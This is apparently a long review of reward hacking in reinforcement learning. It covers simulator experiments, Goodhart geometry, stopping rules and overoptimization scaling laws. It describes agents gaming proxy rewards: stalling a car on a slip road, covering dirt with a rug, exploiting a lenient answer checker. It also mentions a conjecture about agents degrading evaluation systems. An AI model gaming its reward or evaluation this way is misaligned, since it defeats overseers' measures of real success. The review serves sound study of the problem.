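The traffic simulator puts a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers on a highway that either narrows or has a slip road joining it. The human drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula in which each car goes as fast as it can but brakes when it gets close to the car ahead. The agent sets the acceleration of the autonomous cars. It observes the position and speed of only those cars and the cars directly in front of and behind them.

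The epidemic simulator models the spread of Covid-19 through a population with the characteristics of Austin, Texas. Each day the agent receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and can raise, lower or maintain restrictions, which have five levels. In Riverraid, the agent flies a plane along a river, observes the pixels on the screen and chooses among 18 joystick actions. The insulin simulator extends a model of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. Every five minutes, the agent receives the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and chooses the next dose.

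The experiments trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), soft actor-critic (SAC) or IMPALA, depending on the simulator. All three algorithms train an actor network, which chooses actions, together with a critic network, which estimates how much reward will follow. PPO limits how far one update can move the actor, SAC also rewards the actor for keeping its choices varied, and IMPALA collects experience from many copies of the environment at once. Because the algorithm varied across simulators, differences between their results may be partly due to the algorithm.

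### Four ways to make an agent more capable

Most of the evidence comes from varying the size of the network. Pan and colleagues changed the width and depth of the actor and critic together. Depending on the simulator, the largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. The four sharp transitions they marked all occurred as network size varied.

They also varied the other three components of optimisation power, each in one simulator:

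- **Training time, in Riverraid.** The true reward was for staying alive while flying smoothly, and the proxy penalised jerky movement too little. Both rewards rose together at first. Further training then raised the proxy and lowered the true reward.
- **Precision of action, in traffic.** The researchers rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 0.5, for example, a command of 1.3 becomes 1.5, while a step of 0.1 leaves it unchanged. Finer steps lowered the true reward, while the proxy stayed roughly level.
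- **Quality of observation, in the epidemic.** Raising the rate of random testing gives the agent a more accurate picture of the infection. The true reward fell slightly as the rate rose.

These three declines look gradual or slight, so the evidence for sharp transitions in this study rests on network size alone.

The Riverraid result also conflicts with the count of five harmful proxies out of nine. The count excludes the smoothness proxy because larger networks did not lose true reward on it, but longer training did lower the true reward. If harm along any axis counted, the total would be six. A developer who had tested this proxy only by increasing network size would have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

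The precision result is weaker evidence of reward hacking, because a policy that exploits a flaw should gain proxy reward by doing so. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), which describes a teaching exercise, shows how the same bad behaviour can arise without a flawed reward. In its small gridworld, an agent should avoid a pit, and the experimenter edits the reward for falling in. Ending in the pit becomes the best policy only if that reward exceeds 7.774. With a reward of 20, the agent learned to seek the pit in all ten runs, which is a case of misspecification. With a reward of 5, the agent also went to the pit, but only because it had not trained well enough to find the better policy. The researchers at first mistook this second case for reward hacking. To rule out poor training, an experimenter has to check that the policy with the lower true reward also earns more proxy reward.

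### The highway merge

The clearest case of hacking in the study passes that check. On the highway with a slip road, the proxy was the average speed of all vehicles, and the true reward was based on average commute time. Smaller networks learned to bring the autonomous car onto the highway, which slowed the other vehicles slightly. Larger networks stopped the autonomous car on the slip road so that it never merged. Highway traffic then flowed freely, and because the highway cars greatly outnumbered those on the slip road, the average speed went up even though the passengers on the slip road never finished their journeys.

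Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose eleven cars each have to cover 500 metres, and one of them starts on the slip road. If it merges and everyone slows to 8 metres per second, the mean speed is 8 and the mean trip takes 500/8 = 62.5 seconds. Now suppose that the merging car stops and the other ten drive at 10 metres per second, finishing in 50 seconds each. While all eleven are on the road, the mean speed is

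$$\frac{10 \times 10 + 0}{11} \approx 9.1 \text{ metres per second}$$

Once the stopped car has waited 270 seconds, the mean trip time is at least

$$\frac{10 \times 50 + 270}{11} = 70 \text{ seconds}$$

The proxy has risen from 8 to 9.1, but the average journey is 7.5 seconds longer and keeps getting longer while the car stays stopped.

In this example, blocking increases the proxy only if traffic is heavy enough. With $n$ highway cars at 10 metres per second and one car at rest, the mean speed is $10n/(n+1)$, which exceeds 8 only if $n$ is greater than 4. On a quieter road, merging would score higher on the same flawed proxy. The harm from blocking also takes time to show, because the mean trip time so far stays below the 62.5 seconds that merging achieves until the stopped car has waited 187.5 seconds. In a test that ended after two minutes, blocking would therefore look better on both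 measures.

It is not obvious why only the larger networks found this policy. Keeping a car still is no more complicated than timing a merge, so network size probably mattered more for discovering that the hack earns more reward than for representing it. If so, a small network with a better training algorithm might have found it too.

### The epidemic, insulin and Riverraid cases

In the epidemic simulator, where the proxy left out political cost, the larger network tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one. This kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward still fell because its political term penalizes restrictions imposed without clear signs of infection, on the assumption that they may cause unrest. Many public health officials would prefer the larger network's policy. It counts as a failure only because of how the researchers weighted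 unrest against illness.

The insulin case depends on a similar choice. Larger networks lowered the health risk that the proxy measured but gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit for dangerously low blood sugar at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The larger networks' treatment cost more overall, so the true reward fell gradually, because it counts that cost for a patient with little money.

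In one version of Riverraid, a flawed proxy did not lead to harm. The proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the ordinary game score, which comes partly from destroying enemies. Larger networks shot less often, as the proxy encouraged, but they also steered better and survived much longer. They earned points by passing checkpoints, so the game score rose along with the proxy. Both rewards favoured skilful flying, and for these agents that mattered more than the conflict over shooting.

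### What the counts leave open

The experiments covered a wide range of network sizes but tested few sizes within it, which limits what can be concluded from the counts of five and four. The detection benchmark contains between 10 and 23 policies per task. Ten sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale over a ten-thousandfold range would each be about 2.8 times larger than the one before. Even a clear jump between two neighbouring sizes would then locate the transition only to within a factor of about three, and the true reward could fall steadily within that gap. Whether such jumps are partly an artifact of measurement is a separate dispute.

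The researchers also wrote the proxies by hand, knowing the true reward and looking for plausible ways to get it wrong, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail. The networks were small and learned a single task from scratch, whereas a language model starts reinforcement learning with broad knowledge, which may include known exploits.

### Hacking despite a strong correlation

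Pan and colleagues tested whether agreement between the proxy and the true reward protects against hacking, since checking for it before training is a natural defence. For a given network size, they took one checkpoint from the first 1 per cent of training and another from the point where the proxy reward was highest. They ran each for 30 rollouts and calculated the correlation between total proxy reward and total true reward. The correlation was lower for the trained policy than for the early one, but it was still strongly positive, and the larger networks hacked the reward anyway.

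Proxy and true reward can stay correlated even when hacking occurs, because the correlation compares rollouts of the same policy, while hacking involves a change from one policy to another. Suppose a small network's three rollouts earn proxy rewards of 10, 11 and 12 and true rewards of 50, 52 and 54. A larger network's rollouts earn 15, 16 and 17 on the proxy and 20, 22 and 24 on the true reward. Within each network the correlation is perfect, since true reward rises by 2 for each extra point of proxy reward. But moving to the larger network raises the average proxy reward from 11 to 16 and cuts the average true reward from 52 to 22. In traffic, random variation in how smoothly the highway flows could affect speed and commute time together, whether or not a car is stuck on the slip road.

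Thirty rollouts also give only a rough estimate of the correlation. If the measured value is 0.8, the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.90. The main finding needs only a clearly positive correlation, so this uncertainty does not threaten it, but small differences between checkpoints are hard to interpret.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, built a definition of reward hacking around this problem. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true goal under some familiar pattern of behaviour, which they call the base policy. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ trained on such a proxy does worse than the base policy on the true reward $R$:

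$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

where $J$ is the average reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. Average speed meets the condition in the merge simulator, because in ordinary driving fast traffic goes with short journeys. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a slip road, so ordinary driving gives no evidence about what average speed is worth when a car does.

Laidlaw and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward moment by moment, and found that it held under the base policy but broke down under the optimised one. Pan and colleagues compared the totals of whole rollouts and found that the correlation persisted. The two results are compatible, and both are evidence against using a correlation measured before training as a safety check.

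The two studies also use different thresholds for hacking. If a large network does worse than a small one but still better than ordinary human driving, the earlier study counts this as a harmful effect of capability, but the later study's definition does not count it as hacking.

### Later runs in the same simulators

Laidlaw and colleagues retrained agents in the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulators, with five random seeds for each setting, and added a version of the tomato-watering gridworld. Agents trained on the proxy alone did much worse than the base policy in all four environments. The table gives the median true reward, where higher is better.

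| Simulator | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

The traffic agents again learned to block the slip road. But these runs are not independent evidence of how often hacking happens, because the researchers tuned the training settings partly to ensure that hacking occurred when no countermeasures were used. They also started the traffic, epidemic and insulin agents from a copy of the base policy instead of from scratch.

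The insulin experiment also differs from the earlier one, because it swaps the two rewards. The proxy now prioritizes saving money on insulin, and the true reward is the patient's health. An agent trained on the proxy gives too little insulin, and glucose levels move far outside the healthy range. Pan and colleagues had treated the opposite behaviour, generous dosing that protects health at a higher price, as the failure. Both studies use the same simulator, so whether a policy counts as hacking depends on which quantity the researchers treat as the real goal.

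The more useful result for phase transitions comes from Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments with a proxy that penalises the agent for moving away from the base policy. A weaker penalty lets the agent reach a wider range of policies, so it plays a similar role to greater optimisation power, though they did not vary network size. The penalty below is the KL divergence between how often the trained policy and the base policy visit each state-action pair. Each row gives the median true reward in thousands, with the weakest penalty first.

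| Traffic: penalty | Traffic: true reward | Insulin: penalty | Insulin: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | −58.85 | 0.0003 | −497.9 |
| 0.000025 | −56.86 | 0.0006 | −364.3 |
| 0.00005 | −53.39 | 0.0015 | −181.6 |
| 0.0001 | −1.25 | 0.003 | −101.2 |
| 0.00025 | −1.51 | 0.006 | −61.9 |
| 0.0005 | −1.99 | 0.015 | −48.9 |

In the traffic simulator, halving the penalty from 0.0001 to 0.00005 took the true reward from better than human driving to more than twenty times worse. In the insulin simulator, the true reward declined in steps across the whole range. This matches the original study, where traffic had sharp transitions and insulin did not, even though the insulin rewards were reversed. The difference may arise because a traffic agent either lets the car merge or leaves it stuck, while an insulin dose can be wrong by any amount.

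The jump in the traffic results is less clean than the medians make it look. At 0.00005, the standard deviation across the five seeds was 23.8 thousand, about what would result if one run in five had avoided the hack. At 0.0001, it was only 0.07 thousand. Near the threshold, the same settings can therefore produce either a hacking or a non-hacking policy, and with a single run per setting, the apparent location of the transition would depend partly on luck.

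The steepness of the decline depends on both the simulator and the measure of optimisation power, including the kind of penalty used. When Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalised differences in the choice of action, using chi-squared divergence, which punishes rare actions more heavily, the insulin reward also changed abruptly. It fell from −94.2 thousand to −580.7 thousand when they halved the penalty from 0.001 to 0.0005. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step makes individual choices similar to the base policy's, but the shortfalls add up and the patient's glucose ends up at a very different level. A penalty on actions can therefore stay small while the outcome gets much worse.

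Two other studies use these simulators to test remedies, and their methods reflect different views of where a proxy goes wrong. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) suggests that a proxy may need correcting on only a few transitions (single steps from one state to the next). Its method collects preferences between rollouts from the trained policy and rollouts from a reference policy, and mainly lowers the reward on steps that the proxy had rated too highly. The method matched or beat the alternatives tested, and it needed substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. A formula generated the preferences in these experiments, so it remains to be seen how well the method works with people. If errors are this concentrated, that would help explain why a proxy can work well for weak agents,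 which rarely reach the faulty steps, and fail badly for stronger ones.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent against the worst true reward consistent with the measured correlation, without trying to locate the error. Their derivation shows that a strong correlation gives so little protection because it places no limit on the true reward in situations the base policy never reaches, where that reward could be arbitrarily bad. An agent is safe under this approach only if it stays within situations the base policy already covers, so it cannot discover a better policy outside them.

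### When hacking needs little capability

In the highway merge, the true reward collapsed only after a period of good behaviour because the intended policy was easier to find than the hack. If the hack is easier to find, even a weak agent can learn it immediately, without a period of good behaviour first.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated a robot that has to carry four patches of dirt to a bin on a five-by-five grid. The proxy reward counts the cells that a cheap sensor does not read as dirty, and the true reward counts the patches delivered to the bin. The robot can also cover a patch with a rug so that the sensor no longer reads it as dirty. A hand-written policy that covered every patch scored 24.0 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward, while an honest one scored 23.9 and 3.6, so the two were almost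 tied on the proxy.

Osei then trained a small network, with two layers of 128 units, on the proxy for 500 episodes. The true reward stayed near zero throughout, and the final policy covered two patches and delivered none. Covering takes one action, while an honest delivery requires walking to the dirt, picking it up, walking to the bin and dropping it, so random exploration is much more likely to find the cover action first. The experiment used only one layout and one network size, so it cannot show how a more capable agent would behave. But since the proxy rewards the two policies almost equally, it would do little to push a larger network toward the honest one.

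Çağatan and Zhao found a similar pattern in language-model agents they trained in gridworlds. The gap between visible and hidden reward widened at all four model sizes. They attribute this to the models' initial competence, because a model that can already collect some reward settles on the first strategy that works and stops exploring before it finds the safe one. They could not fix this with prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past steps, more precise credit for individual actions, or changes to a setting that keeps the model's choices varied.

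However, more capable models did not always behave worse before training. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini entered the back-and-forth loop after about 36 steps and stayed in it, even though it wrote in its reasoning that it was oscillating. Higher reasoning effort raised its average hidden score from 13 to 21. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, given no description of the task, inferred that it should follow the track and scored 48, close to the best possible.

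## Theory: why more optimisation first helps and then harms

A system with three choices can reproduce the rise and fall in true reward. Suppose an agent chooses among options A, B and C, which have proxy scores of 0, 0.9 and 1 and true scores of 0, 1 and 0.2. The proxy correctly ranks A last but puts C slightly ahead of B, although B is far better. The agent picks each option with a probability proportional to $e^{b \times \text{proxy}}$, where $b$ sets how hard it optimises. At $b = 0$ it picks at random, and as $b$ grows it settles on C, the option with the highest proxy score.

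| $b$ | Picks A | Picks B | Picks C | Mean proxy score | Mean true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 7% | 42% | 51% | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 38% | 62% | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0% | 27% | 73% | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| 30 | 0% | 5% | 95% | 1.00 | 0.24 |

The first rounds of optimisation mostly reduce the probability of A, which scores badly on both the proxy and the true reward. Once the agent almost never chooses A, it can raise its proxy score only by switching from B to C, which raises the proxy score by 0.1 but lowers the true score by 0.8. The true score therefore peaks near $b = 2.7$ and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising.

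The slope of the true score at any $b$ equals the covariance of the two scores under the agent's current choices. Their correlation is 0.58 when the agent chooses at random but −1 when only B and C remain, so further optimisation then lowers the true score. The correlations that Laidlaw and colleagues measured in their simulators broke down in a similar way.

### Policies as points and rewards as directions

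Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, extend this reasoning to tasks with many steps. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state:

$$\eta^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The list of these frequencies, called the occupancy measure, is a point in a space with one axis for each state-action pair. The policy's expected return is the sum of each frequency times its reward, $J_R(\pi) = \eta^{\pi} \cdot R$, so the return is linear in the occupancy measure however complicated the policy's behaviour is.

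The points of all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. Its corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the polytope has $|S|(|A|-1)$ dimensions, so two states and two actions give a polygon. The agent with three options has one state and three actions, so its polytope is a triangle with corners A, B and C.

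Each reward defines a direction in this space, along which the return rises fastest. Only the part of the reward that lies in the polytope's plane matters, because every policy lies in that plane. Karwowski and colleagues measure how wrong a proxy is by the angle between its direction and the true reward's. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. In the three-option example, it is 54 degrees.

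They then model training as steepest ascent, which always moves in the direction of fastest proxy gain. From a starting point inside the polytope, the path runs straight along the proxy's direction, and the true reward also rises if the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. Eventually the path hits a wall, where some action's frequency has reached zero. It then continues along the wall in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

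In the triangle, the path starts at the centre with a true score of 0.40. It reaches the edge when A's probability hits zero, with B at 47 per cent, C at 53 per cent and a true score of 0.58. The path then follows the edge towards C, and the true score drops steadily to 0.20 at the corner.

The true reward may keep rising along a wall, depending on the wall's orientation. A larger task has many walls, and each one bends the path and adds a risk that the true reward will fall. The proxy gain per unit of distance also never increases along the path, so later stretches point further from the proxy's own direction, which makes it easier for the true reward to fall. The model therefore links harder optimisation with a greater chance of harm.

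### Snapping to a different corner

Maximising a linear function over a polytope leads to a corner, and a small change in the function's direction can change which corner. Suppose C's proxy score is 0.89 instead of 1. The fully optimised agent then picks B and earns a true score of 1. At 0.91 it picks C and earns 0.2. The angle between the proxy and the true reward differs by only about one degree in the two cases (48.6 against 49.7). Karwowski and colleagues show the same effect in a task with two states and two actions, where the trained policy jumps from one corner to another once the angle passes a critical value. That value depends on the shape of the polytope, so no single angle is safe for every task.

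The snap is a jump between proxies, not during training. Along a single path of steepest ascent, the true reward changes in straight segments, so its slope can change abruptly at a wall but its value cannot jump. The polytope contains every possible policy, so it does not account for network size. A simple extension, which considers only the policies a given network can carry out, would account for the jumps between network sizes that Pan and colleagues found. If a small network cannot carry out C, its best proxy score comes from B, with a true score of 1. A network just large enough to carry out C moves to that corner, and the true score falls to 0.2 while the proxy rises from 0.9 to 1. The highway merge fits this explanation if the smaller networks could not find the policy of stopping on the slip road.

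The account also allows the true reward to change direction more than once as optimisation intensifies. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) states a theorem that the true reward has at most one interior peak or trough as optimisation of a proxy intensifies, and calls that point the hacking threshold. This cannot hold for every bounded true reward. If proxy scores follow a bell curve and the true reward varies as a sine wave with the proxy, stronger exponential weighting shifts the whole bell curve along the wave, so the average true reward rises and falls repeatedly. In practice, at most one peak seems usual. In the runs by Karwowski and colleagues, the true reward typically either kept rising or rose once and then fell.

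### How common the drop is

To estimate how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated small tasks, including grids, grids with a cliff edge, branching trees, and tasks with random transitions and up to 512 states. For each task they drew two rewards at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies increasingly far from the true reward. They computed the policy for each proxy at a series of optimisation pressures, using an exact planning method instead of training a network.

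The true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3 per cent of the 30,400 resulting data points. Proxies further from the true reward produced larger drops and earlier peaks. Agents that gave more weight to the distant future also had larger drops. The number of states made no detectable difference, which suggests that the problem doesn't fade as tasks grow.

The 19.3 per cent includes drops of any size, and most were small. In the runs that varied how far ahead the agent looked, the fitted average drop was between 0.3 and 1 per cent of the range from the worst policy to the best. The sizes followed a roughly exponential distribution, with many slight drops and a few severe ones. Random rewards also differ from the proxies that designers write, so the figure is weak evidence of how often real proxies fail. The experiment does show that the rise and fall can occur without a special flaw in the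 reward or a quirk of neural networks.

Even the regressional variant of Goodhart's law becomes harmful if extreme errors in the proxy are common enough. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes an intermediate regime, where further optimisation neither helps nor harms. Earlier proofs assumed that the error was independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and find that dependence does not change the outcome when extreme values of both the error and the goal are rare.

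### A rule for stopping in time

If the true reward turns down only after the path hits a wall, a developer could stop training there. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for this that needs the proxy and an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the unknown true reward. Training should stop at the first policy whose next step satisfies

$$\frac{\Delta J}{d} < m \sin\theta$$

Here $\Delta J$ is the proxy reward gained by that step, and $d$ is the distance the step moves the policy's point in the polytope. The constant $m$ is the length of the part of the proxy that lies in the polytope's plane, which is also the largest possible gain per unit of distance. The rule stops training when a step gains too little proxy reward for the distance it moves the policy.

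The sine comes from an argument about angles. Suppose the next step makes an angle $\phi$ with the proxy's direction. The true reward lies within $\theta$ of the proxy, so in the worst case it makes an angle of $\phi + \theta$ with the step. The step can lower the true reward only if $\phi + \theta$ exceeds 90 degrees, that is, if $\cos\phi < \sin\theta$. The gain per unit of distance is $m\cos\phi$, which gives the inequality.

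By the theorem behind the rule, the inequality holds between two policies exactly when some reward within $\theta$ of the proxy gives the earlier policy a higher return. Following the rule therefore guarantees that the true reward has not begun to fall by the stopping point, provided it is within $\theta$ of the proxy. If the proxy's gains also shrink steadily, as they do under steepest ascent, the policy at the stopping point has the best worst-case true reward of any on the path.

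In the triangle, the proxy rises by 0.78 per unit of distance on the first stretch and by 0.07 along the edge. With $\theta$ at 54 degrees the threshold is 0.63, so the rule stops the agent when it reaches the edge, with a true score of 0.58. This is nearly three times the true score after full optimisation, but well below the score of 1 at B. The rule also cannot identify B as the better option. It would stop the agent in the same place for any $\theta$ above about 5 degrees, even if the true reward favoured C.

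Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on the same tasks, giving it the correct angle, and it prevented the drop in every case. The table shows how much true reward the rule lost compared with optimising to the end, for the version of their experiment that controls optimisation by rewarding varied choices.

| Task | Mean loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% |
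| Grid | 29% | 21% |
| Grid with a set path | 41% | 36% |
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |

These losses are much larger than the typical drop that the rule prevents. Even in runs where a drop occurred, stopping early seems, from a fitted line, to have been better on average only if the drop exceeded about a fifth of the reward range. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the method when avoiding a drop is essential. A developer facing a possible collapse like the one in the traffic simulator might reasonably accept a loss of 44 per cent.

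The rule also requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and true rewards. If this limit is too small, the guarantee no longer holds and the policy can do as badly as one trained with no stopping rule. If it is too large, training stops earlier than necessary. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the way the proxy was learned, or from occasional, resource-intensive evaluations of the true reward. They also sketch a procedure that pauses at the stopping point, gathers better information about the true reward, and continues training with an improved proxy.

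Measuring the distance between policies is also difficult because it requires the frequency of every action in every state. This is possible in small grids, but in larger tasks sampling can only approximate these frequencies. For a language model, every unfinished text is a different state, so there are too many frequencies to list, and a practical version would need a cruder measure of distance.

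### Why almost every proxy is hackable

A designer might hope to avoid the problem by finding a proxy that no amount of optimisation could turn against the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove that this is almost never possible. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

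If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. Their main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open region, meaning some policy together with all slight variations on it. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

This follows from the geometry of the polytope. If two rewards point in different directions, even by a fraction of a degree, some small step increases one and decreases the other, and an open region has room for that step. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy does not help, because that set also contains an open region.

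A proxy can be unhackable on a finite list of policies but hackable once the agent may randomise. Suppose a proxy for the three options gives B a score of 1 and gives A and C zero. It ties A and C but never reverses the true order, which is B, C, A, so it is unhackable on that list. A randomising agent can choose A and B half the time each, for a proxy score of 0.5 and a true score of 0.5. It can also choose B 40 per cent of the time and C otherwise, which lowers the proxy score to 0.4 but raises the true score to 0.52. The proxy therefore ranks these two policies in the wrong order.

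Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a minor omission in their proof by adding the condition that the policies' occupancy measures do not all lie on a single line. It also recovers their main theorem as a special case of a broader one.

The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues say. One pair of wrongly ranked policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is trivial or training would never visit either policy. The theorem therefore shows that nearly every proxy could mislead, but whether it does depends on the path that optimisation takes through the polytope. Laidlaw and colleagues use a less strict definition, which counts only a fall in true reward below that of a base policy.

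A hackable proxy can still be useful if the agent optimises it only to a limited degree. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an agent that pursues a fixed proxy defined over outcomes. They prove that if the agent is capable enough, staying above a safety threshold requires the proxy to carry a certain amount of information about the true reward. That amount grows as any particular outcome becomes harder to bring about, and they argue that it would be impractically large in realistic settings. They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, which states that however little information the designer can supply, some proxy, optimised to some limited degree, beats an uninformed policy.

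The first result assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about others. A second version allows outcomes to share values within groups, but not between them. People's preferences are surely more regular than that, so less information would be required, though the paper doesn't calculate how much less.

### Why hacking can start suddenly

The polytope accounts for an abrupt turn, but it does not explain why hacking can stay negligible for most of a run and then take over. Several theories from 2026 offer different mechanisms for this.

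One explanation depends on how rare the hack is at the start. When training maximises reward minus a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the optimal policy gives each behaviour a probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$. The three-option agent follows the same formula, with $b = 1/\beta$ and random choice as its starting point. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) observes that behaviour can therefore seem to change suddenly when the reward gap or $\beta$ crosses a threshold.

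Suppose a hack earns 1 point more than honest work and begins with odds of one in a million. Its odds become $10^{-6} \times e^{b}$, so it makes up about 0.1 per cent of behaviour at $b = 7$, 10 per cent at $b = 11.6$ and 90 per cent at $b = 16$. The decline in the three-option example was slower because C's proxy advantage over B was only 0.1, which meant the same shift in odds needed ten times the increase in $b$. The formula describes an ideal endpoint, but a real training run must sample the hack before it can reward it, and a hack that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

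A feedback loop can have a similar effect during training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses training in which an automatic checker sometimes accepts wrong answers. If $p$ is the share of answers the checker accepts and $q$ is the share of accepted answers that are hacks, correct answers make up $p(1-q)$ of the total. When $p$ rises from 50 to 60 per cent and $q$ rises from 30 to 45 per cent, correct answers fall from 35 to 33 per cent even though the reward rises. The share of correct answers falls whenever the loss from a growing $q$ outweighs the gain from a growing $p$.

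They find that $q$ grows when the sum of two terms is positive:

$$L + q\,D > 0$$

$D$ measures how much the parameter changes that favour hacks differ from those that favour correct answers, and it is never negative. $L$, called leakage, is positive if updates that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct ones, and negative if they do the reverse. Because $q$ multiplies $D$, the pressure towards hacks increases as they become more common. If $L$ is −0.2 and $D$ is 1, hacks become less common while they make up less than 20 per cent of accepted answers and more common above that. Both $L$ and $D$ shift as the model changes, so this threshold can move during a run.

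Their simulations of simple one-step choices agreed with this. When the hacked share started at 10 per cent, correctness rose along with the reward. When it started at 30 per cent, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50 per cent it only fell. They then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits in a sequence, using a checker that looked only at the last two. By the end, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's test answers, and 2.2 per cent of the test answers were correct. They had first taught the model to hack in about 30 per cent of its answers, so the experiment shows how the loop makes an existing hack dominant but not how a rare hack starts. Deng and colleagues forecast onset using a similar loop, in which each batch of rollouts changes the odds for the next.

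Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, explain jumps by a trade-off between performance and simplicity. Their theory idealises training as a form of Bayesian inference, in which evidence gradually shifts belief among policies. After $n$ episodes, the approximate cost of a policy is

$$n\,G + \lambda \ln n$$

where $G$ is its regret, the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy, and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. The policy with the lowest cost dominates. Suppose a simple policy has a regret of 0.1 and a complexity of 2, and a complex one has no regret and a complexity of 10. Their costs are equal at about 500 episodes. At 400 the simple policy is favoured by nearly 3,000 to 1, and at 600 the complex one is favoured by nearly 7,000 to 1. A small, steady advantage produces an abrupt switch.

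They looked for such switches in a gridworld where an agent searches for cheese, which was often in the top-left corner. The agent first moved up and left at random, then headed reliably for the top-left region, and finally went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Regret fell sharply at each change, while the estimated complexity rose.

The cheese reward had no flaw, so this experiment is not evidence about hacking. If the reward were a proxy, $G$ would measure lost proxy reward, and a complicated hack that earned slightly more than the intended behaviour could replace it just as abruptly. A hack simpler than the intended behaviour should appear early, as covering the dirt did in Osei's cleaning gridworld.

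Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, conjecture that there is a different kind of threshold, a level of capability beyond which agents stop gaming an evaluation and start degrading the evaluation system itself. They support this with a partial formal analysis.

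## Experiments that use a large reward model as the true reward

Several of the declines in the simulators were sudden, but experiments on language models that use a larger reward model as the true reward have mostly found gradual ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, published in October 2022 by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, introduced this design.

Their 6-billion-parameter gold model stood in for human judges, and the proxies trained on its labels had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers took a 1.2-billion-parameter policy already trained on human demonstrations to follow instructions, optimised it against one proxy at a time, and used the gold model only to score the results.

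They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes $n$ answers, and the proxy reward model picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning, here with PPO, changes the policy itself. In both cases the researchers measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting policy, which for best-of-n has a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

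Choosing among 1,000 answers corresponds to 5.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), and choosing among 60,000 corresponds to 10.

### Two curves and their peaks

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting policy's average gold score to zero. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

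where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, $a$ sets the early gain and $b$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite.

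Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at

$$d = \frac{a}{2b}, \quad \text{with a gold score of } \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

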